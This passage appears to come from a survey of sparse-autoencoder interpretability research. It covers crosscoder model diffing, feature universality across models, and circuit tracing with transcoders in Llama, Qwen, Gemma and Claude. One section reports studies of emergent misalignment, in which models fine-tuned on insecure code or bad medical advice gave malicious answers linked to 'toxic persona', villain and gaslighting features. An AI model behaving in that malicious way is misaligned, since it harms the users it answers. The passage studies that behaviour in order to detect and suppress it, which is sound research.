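BatchTopK labelled far fewer features as chat-only than L1 did, but was better at finding features that really were. Among the 2,442 features with the highest $\Delta$ on Llama-3.1-8B, 382 had a ratio below 0.2, compared with 234 for L1. On two narrower fine-tunes, a medical version of Gemma and a Qwen model with extra reinforcement learning on reasoning, L1 identified 246 and 59 features as new, nearly all wrongly, while BatchTopK identified none.

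In Gemma, the chat-only features included ones for harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's feelings. About 40% were active mainly on the special tokens that mark conversation turns, which supports Goodfire's guess that such tokens matter for chat behaviour. For Llama, the researchers had to replace several of these tokens with ordinary ones because the model represents them so differently. The crosscoder may therefore have missed features that depend on the special tokens.

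Minder and colleagues also added the crosscoder's features to the base model's activations in Gemma and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. This closed 78% of the gap between the two models' predictions over the first nine tokens measured, but only 59% over whole replies. Over whole replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried at least as much information about the difference as the part it reconstructed.

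A crosscoder can't show whether fine-tuning creates new concepts or reuses old ones. Both models share the same activation value $f_j$ for each feature, so an old concept that becomes active in new contexts can look the same as a new one. The features that the crosscoder labels as chat-specific could therefore be due to feature drift.

### Persona features and broad misbehaviour

After researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on insecure code, it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they call emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* traced this to a few SAE features for undesirable characters, above all a "toxic persona". As *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes the method, researchers first pick out the features whose activity changes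 most after fine-tuning, then test which of them affect the model's replies.

*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* partly reproduced the result on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers trained SAEs on the original chat models, then fine-tuned the models on harmful data such as bad medical advice. They averaged each version's activations over the same prompts, subtracted the original average from the new one, and looked for features whose directions matched the difference. Features for villains and gaslighting had become more active. Because the SAEs were trained before the fine-tuning, the original models already had directions for both. These are initial results from a project in Anthropic's Fellows programme, which stopped early when its members learned of OpenAI's work.

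Fine-tuning can also weaken good behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* took the 1,000 features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice and turned each one back up. Some features associated with a helpful assistant counteracted the misalignment. A search limited to features whose activity rose would have missed them.

The fine-tuning method also matters. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compared full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B with LoRA, which trains only small additions to the weights, and found that whether training used a persona direction depended on the method. When Drake and Eberstadt transplanted the direction into a model that shared only its pretraining with the source model, 2.83% of that model's answers were misaligned. This suggests that related models can share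 such a direction, though its effect there was small.

### Features that change steadily

Comparing a model only before and after fine-tuning can pick out features that changed for reasons unrelated to the behaviour of interest. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) looked for gradual trends instead. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions, varying the share of answers unknown to the base model from 0% to 100% in seven steps. After the longest training, the model trained only on known facts answered 33.3% of separate questions correctly, compared with 17.8% for the one trained only on unknown facts.

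They ran one *Llama Scope* dictionary from the middle layer on all the fine-tuned versions. For each feature, they averaged its activity and tested whether it rose or fell consistently with the share of unknown facts. They repeated this on 1,000 random resamples of the questions and kept only features that were among the 1,000 largest significant changes every time. Finally, they steered the worst model with each candidate. These were the best features of each kind:

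| Activity as unknown facts increase | Steering | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Up | 19.1% |
| Rises | Down | 21.5% |
| Falls | Up | 21.7% |
| Falls | Down | 23.8% |

Steering with the best single feature recovered 6 of the 15.5 percentage points of accuracy between the two models. The model trained on known facts also got about 78% of the corrected answers right. Dimakopoulos and colleagues conclude that some of the lost facts were still stored but had become harder to retrieve. Steering with features that showed no trend mostly reduced accuracy.

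The best result came from further suppressing a feature whose activity had already fallen. If that fall had caused the forgetting, reversing it should have helped most. The features clearly affect recall, but the changes in their activity may not be what damaged it, and Dimakopoulos and colleagues say they have not established the mechanism of forgetting. Many of the corrected answers concerned countries and capitals, so the gains may not extend to other kinds of facts.

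### Predicting side effects before training

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, used features to estimate which subjects a fine-tune would affect before running it. They put worked examples from the training data into the prompt and recorded the 100 features whose activity changed most. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 57 of these were also among the 100 that changed most in actual fine-tuning.

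They then measured how strongly examples from another subject affected the same features. If $D$ is the set of 100 features and $h_j$ is the activity of feature $j$, the score for a subject is the average over its questions $x$ of

$$\sum_{j\in D}\big(h_j(\text{examples},\,x) - h_j(x)\big)^2$$

A high score predicts a large change in performance. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems lowered its performance in engineering by 12.0% but in business by only 0.1%. Across subjects, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was above 0.75 for the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models tested. The calculation included only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which probably raised the correlation.

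The score predicts the size of a change but not whether performance will rise or fall. In these tests performance nearly always fell, so the size was still useful for deciding which subjects needed extra training data. The method did poorly for reinforcement learning on Qwen because worked examples were a worse guide to which features would change. Using the features that had actually changed restored the correlation, but identifying them required training the model first.

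## Finding the same features in different models

An SAE trained on a base model often works on the chat version because the chat model started from the base model's weights. Models that different companies train from scratch don't share starting weights, and the idea that they learn the same features anyway is called universality. The survey *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) distinguishes this from universality of circuits, which concerns how models combine features to do a task.

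A claim that two models have the same features can mean any of three things:

- They represent the same concepts. For example, both have a feature that is active on Arabic text.
- Their concepts have the same geometry. If Monday is closer to Tuesday than to Paris in one model, the same is true in the other.
- They have the same individual features, so each entry in one dictionary has a counterpart in the other.

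Two models can share concepts and geometry without sharing individual features, because two dictionaries can divide the same circle of weekdays differently.

### Matching features by activity

Researchers can't directly compare feature directions from two models. The activations may have different widths, and even when the widths match, the coordinates usually don't correspond. A LessWrong post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, compares transformers that differ only in their random starting weights. Their residual streams differ by a rotation that looks random, and an SAE trained on one model fails on the other.

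A rotation can hide the similarity between two models' features. Suppose one model's features for Monday, Tuesday and Paris point along $(1,0)$, $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0,1)$. In a second model, all three are rotated by 90 degrees, to $(0,1)$, $(-0.6,0.8)$ and $(-1,0)$. The two Monday features have a cosine similarity of 0, so they look unrelated. But the distances between features are the same in both models: 0.63 from Monday to Tuesday, 0.89 from Tuesday to Paris and 1.41 from Monday to Paris.

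Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore matched features by their activity before comparing geometry. They ran the same text through two models that used the same tokenizer. If feature $i$ of the first model has activity $f_i(t)$ on token $t$, and feature $j$ of the second has activity $g_j(t)$, their correlation is

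$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t \big(f_i(t)-\bar f_i\big)\big(g_j(t)-\bar g_j\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \big(f_i(t)-\bar f_i\big)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t \big(g_j(t)-\bar g_j\big)^2}}$$

Lan and colleagues paired each feature with the one it correlated with most in the other model. They dropped pairs that were most active on punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose five strongest tokens had no word in common. They also dropped pairs in which several features had the same partner. About 20% of the pairs usually remained.

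They compared the geometry of these pairs with two measures that rotation doesn't affect. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks the distances between features within each model and checks whether the two rankings agree. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds the main directions of variation in each set of features and measures how well linear maps can line them up. As a baseline, the researchers shuffled the pairs.

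| Models compared | Features | Measure | Matched | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | All remaining pairs | SVCCA | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | All remaining pairs | RSA | 0.195 | 0.0004 |
| Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M | 24 for emotions | SVCCA | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B | 21 for countries | SVCCA | 0.39 | 0.17 |

All of these results are for middle layers, which matched best. The result for countries could have been chance ($p = 0.07$), but the others were far above the baseline. The low RSA score means distances between features agreed only loosely, even where linear maps aligned the two sets well.

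The match between two Llama models was weaker. At layer 25 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B, SVCCA was 0.3 and only 7% of pairs passed the filters. Later layers scored lower in the other families too, and the two Llama dictionaries differed in size and type, so the weaker match may not be due to differences between the models themselves.

These scores cover only the pairs that passed the filters, which favoured features with words in common. They are good evidence that some features have a similar geometry in both models, but they provide little evidence about the 80% or so that the filters removed.

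Wang, Ge and colleagues compared more distant designs in *Towards Universality* (2024). They trained SAEs on a transformer and on the recurrent model Mamba, and found that most features were similar. How many features count as similar depends on how close a match has to be. Ognev and colleagues say that matching methods of this kind pair only a minority of features. To judge any such figure, we also need to know how well two dictionaries would match if the models were identical.

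### Two dictionaries for the same Llama model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the SAE's starting weights. They then matched features one-to-one between SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

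SAEs trained on the same MLP block in Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs for Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, shared 42% with dictionaries a quarter of the size. Among nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE was active on word fragments, often in languages other than English. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might have concluded that the model had no feature for these citations.

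This limits what a comparison between models can show. Two identical copies of Llama 3 8B, each with its own dictionary of this kind, would share about 30% of their features. A 30% match between Llama and another model, under an equally strict rule, would therefore be as much agreement as anyone could expect, and a 20% match would be two-thirds of that. The unmatched features aren't evidence that the models differ. Matching two such dictionaries could also never show that the models have all their individual features in common, even if they did.

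The ceiling depends on how the SAE is built and trained. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active features per token, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier work with small L1 dictionaries on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, found that they shared more than 90% of their features. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries also use an L1 penalty, which should raise the ceiling, but they are much larger, which should lower it.

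Starting SAEs from the same seed can also create false agreement between them. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed. They think this probably explains another group's success in matching features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Lan and colleagues also used Gemma Scope, but Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have activations of different widths, so the two models' SAEs can't have started from identical directions.

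### Which features come back

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined which features depend on the seed. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared in the other runs, again requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for a match. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

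Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to spelling. Their labels mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features. If Llama is similar, the 30% overlap understates how much of the important content two dictionaries share, but Gerasimov and colleagues tested only GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Pythia models.

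Longer training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features, but they explained 83–86% of the variance, compared with 89% for the main TopK version.

The unstable features rarely came back individually, but as a group they covered nearly the same directions in every run, so they weren't random noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly each time, while features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, and the seed affects which set the SAE learns. SAEs trained on the same model can therefore find the same geometry without finding the same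 individual features, as Bhalla and colleagues also found in Llama-3.1-8B.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Almost no features were stable across seeds, yet automatic labels could still score well. Stability across seeds is therefore better evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned than a high-scoring label is.

SAEs for recurrent memory have the same problem. Young found that fewer than 1% of features matched across seeds, using a stricter similarity threshold of 0.9. Across seeds, the SAEs did reliably produce similar numbers of each of two broad types of feature, those closely aligned with the model's own writes to memory and those that were not.

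### One dictionary for several models

Separate dictionaries may differ partly by accident, so researchers can instead train one dictionary on several models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) does this by first building a common activation space with 3,072 dimensions. Each model has two adapters, a linear map into the space and another out of it, and all the models share two small networks. Training adjusts the adapters and networks so that one model's activation, once mapped into the common space, can be used to reconstruct both itself and the other models' activations for the same text. Training also brings the points that different models produce for the same text closer together.

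Kim and colleagues built the common space from Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B. They then froze it and added OLMo-2-7B by training only OLMo's adapters. They trained a single TopK SAE in the common space on data from the first four models. The SAE has 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time. It left 0.132 to 0.145 of the variance unexplained on those four models and 0.106 on OLMo.

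Kim and colleagues measured whether the models activated the same features by dividing the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, as Galichin and colleagues had done for base and chat models. This overlap was about 0.60 for every pair of models, including pairs with OLMo, compared with 0.001 for random choices. If two models each have 32 active features and share 24 of them, the overlap is $24/40 = 0.60$, so about three-quarters of the active features were shared. Kim and colleagues also compared the inputs that most strongly activated the same feature in different models. The median overlap was 0.569, but they measured this for only 590 candidate features of the 32,768.

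The low unexplained variance for OLMo is misleading because Kim and colleagues measured it inside the common space, and moving OLMo's activations into that space and back already loses about a quarter of their variance. Replacing OLMo's activations with the shared SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.398, more than for any of the other four models. Using an SAE trained on OLMo alone raised it by 0.128. For Llama, the increases were 0.268 with the shared SAE and 0.090 with an SAE trained on Llama alone.

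Kim and colleagues also selected models that were likely to fit, by testing whether a linear map could translate each model's activations into Llama's accurately enough to pick out the right text from 4,096 options. Four of nine candidates succeeded more than 98% of the time. The other five, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B, succeeded less than 5% of the time, and the researchers left them out. Their results therefore support a common space only for compatible models.

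Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE, a single dictionary of 32,768 features, on four models of about a billion parameters, including a Gemma 3 model. A model that fails a linear test like Kim's may therefore still have the common features. In half of the training steps, all four models jointly determine which 128 features activate, and in the other half one randomly chosen model determines them. SharedSAE is trained to reconstruct all four models' activations from each model's feature values.

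After training, the dictionary works with each model alone. When features were selected separately for each of the four models, the selections shared an average of 59 of the 128 features for a token, compared with about 3 by chance. Ognev and colleagues also wrote four labels for each of 90 features, one from each model's strongest examples. In 88 cases, all four labels described the same concept, though most of these features came from a group already selected for high agreement between models.

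The features' effects were less similar across models. When the researchers strengthened the same feature in two models, the 30 tokens it promoted most in each had a median overlap of 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched features. The true similarity is probably higher, because a feature can promote the same idea in different languages. One feature for geological layers promoted English words such as "sedimentary" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen.

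### Finding common features or creating them

Both methods train the models to agree, so some of the apparent agreement could come from the dictionary itself. The best evidence that avoids this problem comes from dictionaries that Ognev and colleagues trained separately and then matched by correlation.

| What the researchers matched | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Raw coordinates of activations from different models | 0.14 |
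| Features of separate SAEs for different models | 0.45 |
| Features of two SAEs for Qwen3 with different seeds | 0.77 |
| SharedSAE features, with each model choosing alone | 0.79 |

Features from separate SAEs correlate much better than raw coordinates, so the models have something in common before any joint training. But they match less well than two dictionaries for the same model, so the seed alone doesn't explain the gap, and some of it probably reflects real differences between the models. The figure for Qwen3 comes from a single pair of SAEs, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

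A test on an earlier version of SharedSAE gives a rough idea of how much the training adds to the agreement. Dropping the requirement that models rebuild one another's activations lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. The models still selected features together, so even 0.70 may include some agreement imposed by training. On Wikipedia text, which SharedSAE wasn't trained on, the median correlation was 0.72, so the agreement isn't limited to the training text.

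Ognev and colleagues also trained the dictionary with one model left out at a time, froze it and then added the missing model. The new model's features correlated with the others' as strongly as if it had been included from the start. On average, the shared dictionary explained about 98% as much of the new model's variance as a separate SAE trained on that model. However, the new model's encoder learns to reproduce which features are active in the original models. The result shows that the new model's activations contain the information needed to do this in a form a linear encoder can read, but a dictionary trained only on that model might still divide the information differently.

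Ognev and colleagues ran a more direct check, using artificial data to test what happens when models have nothing in common. When three artificial models shared 512 known concepts, the shared dictionary recovered them as well as separate dictionaries did. In a control where the models shared no concepts, recovery collapsed.

For real language models, researchers could add a model with random weights to the shared dictionary as a control. Its activations would still carry information about the current token, so features for single words might well appear to be shared, but features for abstract concepts should not. If those also appeared to be shared, the dictionary would be creating the agreement between models.

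### Looking for differences between Llama and Qwen

A dictionary trained to favour shared features is poorly suited to finding differences between models. Researchers had used crosscoders to compare base models with their fine-tuned versions. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) adapted the method to models with different architectures. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder reserves some features for each model, to separate what is unique to one from what both share. The work came from Anthropic and its Fellows programme, but all the models studied were open.

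The researchers didn't specify in advance which differences to look for. When they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they found a feature for American exceptionalism in the Llama model and one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in the Qwen model. A DeepSeek reasoning model built on Qwen3-8B also had a feature for alignment with the party. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had a mechanism for refusing requests on copyright grounds.

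These differences are plausible given where the companies are based, but a feature assigned to one model doesn't prove the other lacks the concept. Minder and colleagues had shown that a crosscoder can mislabel shared features as exclusive when comparing base and chat models. A different seed might also have changed which features appeared. Asking both models the same political questions would be a useful check, since their answers don't depend on the crosscoder.

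None of these studies includes Claude. Matching features by activity requires both models' activations on the same text, and only Anthropic can record Claude's. Outsiders can compare published labels and experimental results, which are sometimes similar. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku and some open models both have features that track the position in a line of text. This suggests that the models represent some of the same concepts, but it can't show whether their individual features match. To compare Claude with Llama, Anthropic would also need to train at least two dictionaries on Claude with different seeds and measure how closely their features match, so that it knows how good a match to expect.

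## Tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in Llama

A dictionary shows which features are active on a token, but not how one feature leads to another or to the model's answer. To find that out, researchers trace circuits, chains of features in which earlier ones activate later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described the method that Anthropic used on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Other groups soon rebuilt it for Llama and other open models.

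### Replacing the MLP blocks

Ordinary SAEs are hard to use for tracing circuits. Each one describes the activation at one point in the model, and an MLP block with thousands of neurons lies between that point and the next. How those neurons respond to a change in one feature depends on the rest of the input.

A transcoder avoids the problem by replacing the block and predicting its output from its input. It uses only a few active features, each with an encoder vector and a decoder vector as in an SAE. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, accurate and readable as SAEs. They then used transcoders to study a circuit in GPT-2 small.

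Their transcoders are per-layer, meaning that each one imitates a single MLP block. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder on Claude. Its features also read from one layer, but each has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP output and for every later one. If $\mathbf{f}^{k}$ lists the feature values at layer $k$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\,\mathbf{f}^{k}$$

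All the layers train together, with a loss that adds up their squared errors and a sparsity penalty.

Cross-layer features are useful because models often add the same signal to the residual stream at several layers. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so after normalization, earlier information becomes relatively weaker unless later blocks add it again. Per-layer transcoders need a separate feature at each layer where this happens, while a cross-layer transcoder can represent all the repetitions with one feature.

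### From a prompt to a graph

A replacement model uses transcoders in place of every MLP block and keeps the original attention blocks. Errors in early layers feed into later ones, so it often differs from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a small 18-layer research model, using words that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in about half of cases.

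To study one prompt, the researchers therefore build a corrected version, the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction. They add these differences back as fixed error terms. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) and the normalization factors at their recorded values. The local replacement model gives exactly the original output on this prompt, but it would do so even if the features were wrong, because the error terms supply whatever the features miss.

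With these parts frozen, the effect of one feature on a later one is linear. The only nonlinear step left is the threshold that each feature applies to its own total input. For per-layer transcoders, the attribution from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,\big(J_{s\to t}\,\mathbf{d}_s\big)\cdot\mathbf{e}_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $\mathbf{d}_s$ is its decoder vector and $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. The Jacobian $J_{s\to t}$ maps a change where $s$ writes to a change where $t$ reads, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads but not through the original MLP blocks. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so its attribution is the sum of one such term for each layer it writes to before $t$.

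Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers per token. Feature $s$ is active at strength 2 on an earlier token and has decoder vector $(1,3)$. An attention head at the last token gives that earlier token 60% of its attention and swaps the two numbers as it copies them. The frozen normalization then halves the result, so the decoder vector arrives as

$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times (3,\,1) = (0.9,\,0.3)$$

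If $t$ has encoder vector $(2,-1)$, the attribution is $2 \times (1.8 - 0.3) = 3.0$. Other parts of the model also contribute to $t$, and the total input is exactly the sum of the contributions:

| Source | Attribution to $t$ | Share of absolute total |
|---|---|---|
| Feature $s$ | +3.0 | 56% |
| Another feature | −1.2 | 22% |
| The token itself | +0.4 | 7% |
| Error term | +0.8 | 15% |
| Total | +3.0 | 100% |

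If $t$ has a threshold of 1, it is active at strength 3. Without $s$, the input to $t$ would be 0, so $t$ would be inactive.

Doing this for every active feature and for the likeliest next tokens produces the attribution graph. Its nodes are features, input tokens, error terms and outputs, and its edges are the attributions. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They turn the attributions into shares, as in the last column above, and multiply the shares along each path. If $t$ supplies half of the absolute input to the answer, then $s$ influences the answer through $t$ by $0.5 \times 0.56 = 0.28$. With the direct shares in a matrix $A$, the total influence over paths of every length is

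$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

People then label the remaining features and group those that do the same job on that prompt. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model has to complete the acronym of a made-up organization, the National Digital Analytics Group. Three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but all that matters here is that the word starts with D, so they go into one group, or supernode. Grouping is also necessary because single features can be narrow. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve.

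In the last step, the researchers intervene on the original model by changing the activity of a group of features and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. In the acronym example, suppressing the features for "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the features for saying "DA". With attention frozen, a direct effect of one feature on the next is almost bound to appear, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights. The informative part of the test is therefore whether suppressing the first feature in a chain also affects the third.

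### How closely the transcoders fit

Ameisen and colleagues published these figures for their largest cross-layer transcoders:

| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18-layer research model |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 30 million | 10 million |
| Training tokens | About 16 billion | About 3 billion |
| Normalized reconstruction error | 21.7% | 11.5% |
| Average active features per token | 235 | 88 |

Claude's transcoder has three times as many features as the research model's, but nearly twice the error. The 50% next-token match was measured on the research model, so it can't be used as a score for Claude.

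Cross-layer transcoders take up far more memory than per-layer ones. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, and its activations are 2,048 numbers wide. With 65,536 features per layer, the encoders have $16 \times 65{,}536 \times 2{,}048$ parameters, or about 2.1 billion. Per-layer decoders add the same number, for a total of 4.3 billion. In a cross-layer transcoder, each first-layer feature has 16 decoder vectors, each second-layer feature has 15, and so on. That makes 136 decoder matrices instead of 16 and a total of about 20.4 billion parameters, many times the size of Llama-3.2-1B. For Google's Gemma 2, Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a modest cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours to train on one H100 graphics processor for the 2B model and 3,844 hours for the 9B. They found the extra compute per feature worthwhile, because fewer features gave equally good graphs.

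Cross-layer graphs also have shorter paths. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the research model's per-layer graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer graph reduced to features in the first layer. The average path from prompt to answer was 3.7 steps in the per-layer graph and 2.3 in the cross-layer graph.

Shorter paths are less likely to pass through an error term. If features supply 90% of the input at each step, 81% of the influence can be traced back through two steps, but only 66% through four. Two scores measure how much of a graph is explained by features rather than errors. Completeness is the share of the nodes' direct inputs that comes from something other than errors, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. On one example prompt,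 completeness was almost the same for the two kinds of transcoder (0.80 for cross-layer and 0.78 for per-layer), but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Cross-layer transcoders also scored better on average over a larger set of prompts.

A shorter graph is not necessarily more accurate. In the per-layer graph for Copenhagen, the city's features activated a Denmark feature, and the city and country features then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction, so if it really happens in the model, the simpler graph leaves out part of the mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both kinds of replacement model, the two predicted the direction of the resulting changes about equally well. The per-layer version predicted the overall change more accurately one layer later, but its errors then built up slightly faster.

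*The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues, August 2025) repeated the comparison of cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on the open models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Cross-layer transcoders did better on both, though per-layer ones were not dramatically worse. The researchers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode, which runs Neuronpedia.

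The group also tried skip transcoders, which add a linear map from a block's input to its output. Signals could then pass through these maps from layer to layer, which might give some of the benefit of cross-layer features with less compute. On GPT-2, skip transcoders reconstructed MLP outputs more accurately but usually had lower replacement scores. The researchers suspect that the linear maps also pass on errors from earlier layers. On Llama, skip transcoders seemed to help somewhat, but less than cross-layer transcoders.

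### Open tools and the models they cover

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a free library that builds the graphs, displays them and runs the interventions. It comes with per-layer transcoders for Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and cross-layer transcoders for the Llama and Gemma models only. Transcoders are often much larger than the model they describe, so the library keeps their decoders on disk and loads them when needed. A GPU with 15 GB of memory is enough for Gemma-2-2B, and larger models need up to 40 GB. People without a GPU can make graphs on the Neuronpedia website, where users had made over 7,000 by August 2025.

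Hanna and colleagues reproduced two of Anthropic's findings in Gemma-2-2B. The model uses an intermediate step when it names a state's capital, and it has separate features for a concept and for the language of the answer. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used cross-layer transcoders to study how GPT-2, a smaller model, compares numbers. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* says that the graphs from such small models generally make sense, though some pieces are missing or unreadable, and that the behaviours were often less interesting than Claude's.

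Later studies used per-layer transcoders to trace circuits in larger models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, traced how Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters prepare for words they have not yet generated. They call this the largest study of feature circuits in open models. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, extended the method to image and text inputs in Gemma-3-4B.

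Training new cross-layer transcoders remains hard for outsiders. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) provides software for the whole process, from recording activations to labelling features. The software divides the features among several processors and compresses the stored activations. For one Llama-3.2-1B run, compression reduced them from about 20 terabytes to about 4. That run covered 300 million tokens and 65,536 features per layer, and took 17 hours on eight H100s. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These aren't comparable with the 0.61 above, because that score came from one prompt on a different model.

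The graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku use a cross-layer transcoder, while the published graphs for eight-billion-parameter Llama models use per-layer transcoders. If a Llama graph is longer than a Claude graph for the same task, the transcoder may be the reason, rather than the model.

### Why a head attends where it does

Freezing the attention patterns makes the arithmetic exact, but the resulting graph doesn't show why the model attended to a particular word. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later says "Aunt" again, and Claude continues with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which shows that the model copied the word but not how it selected that word to copy. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this gap made their graphs essentially useless.

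Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) added an explanation of attention. The method splits each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Anthropic later used the same approach to study Claude's wrong answers to users who mean harm. In the Aunt Sally example, features for names of aunts and uncles are active on both "Sally" and the second "Aunt", and together they increase the attention between the two words. When the researchers suppressed this feature on "Sally" only in the input to the relevant heads, Claude stopped copying the name and suggested generic aunts' names. They had to do this for roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, probably because other heads take over when some stop attending to "Sally".

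The graph also needs to record which head carried each signal, and transcoders make this difficult. Between two transcoder features several layers apart, a signal can pass through many chains of heads. With 20 heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer, there are $21^5$ possible chains over five layers, about four million. Kamath and colleagues therefore switched to SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention block. If $\mathbf{v}_s$ and $\mathbf{v}_t$ are the two features' decoder vectors, head $h$ contributes

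$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(\mathbf{v}_t^\top O_h V_h\,\mathbf{v}_s\big)\times \text{attention}_h$$

where $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the matrices with which the head reads and writes information, and the last factor is the share of attention it gives to the source token.

This solution brings back a problem that transcoders had removed, because the edges again pass through the original MLP neurons. They are therefore no longer linear and may hold only for the exact prompt. The method also explains the attention scores but not how a token's share of attention depends on the other tokens' scores. A head has a fixed amount of attention to divide, so a token can receive more because the others scored low. Researchers still have to look for such cases by hand.

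Open models now have a version of this. OpenMOSS, an open research group, trained sparse features for the attention blocks to use alongside transcoders. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that Neuronpedia can make such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, including the pairs of features that made each head attend where it did. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive tool that Anthropic has since built for examining individual attention heads.

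### Where the trail stops

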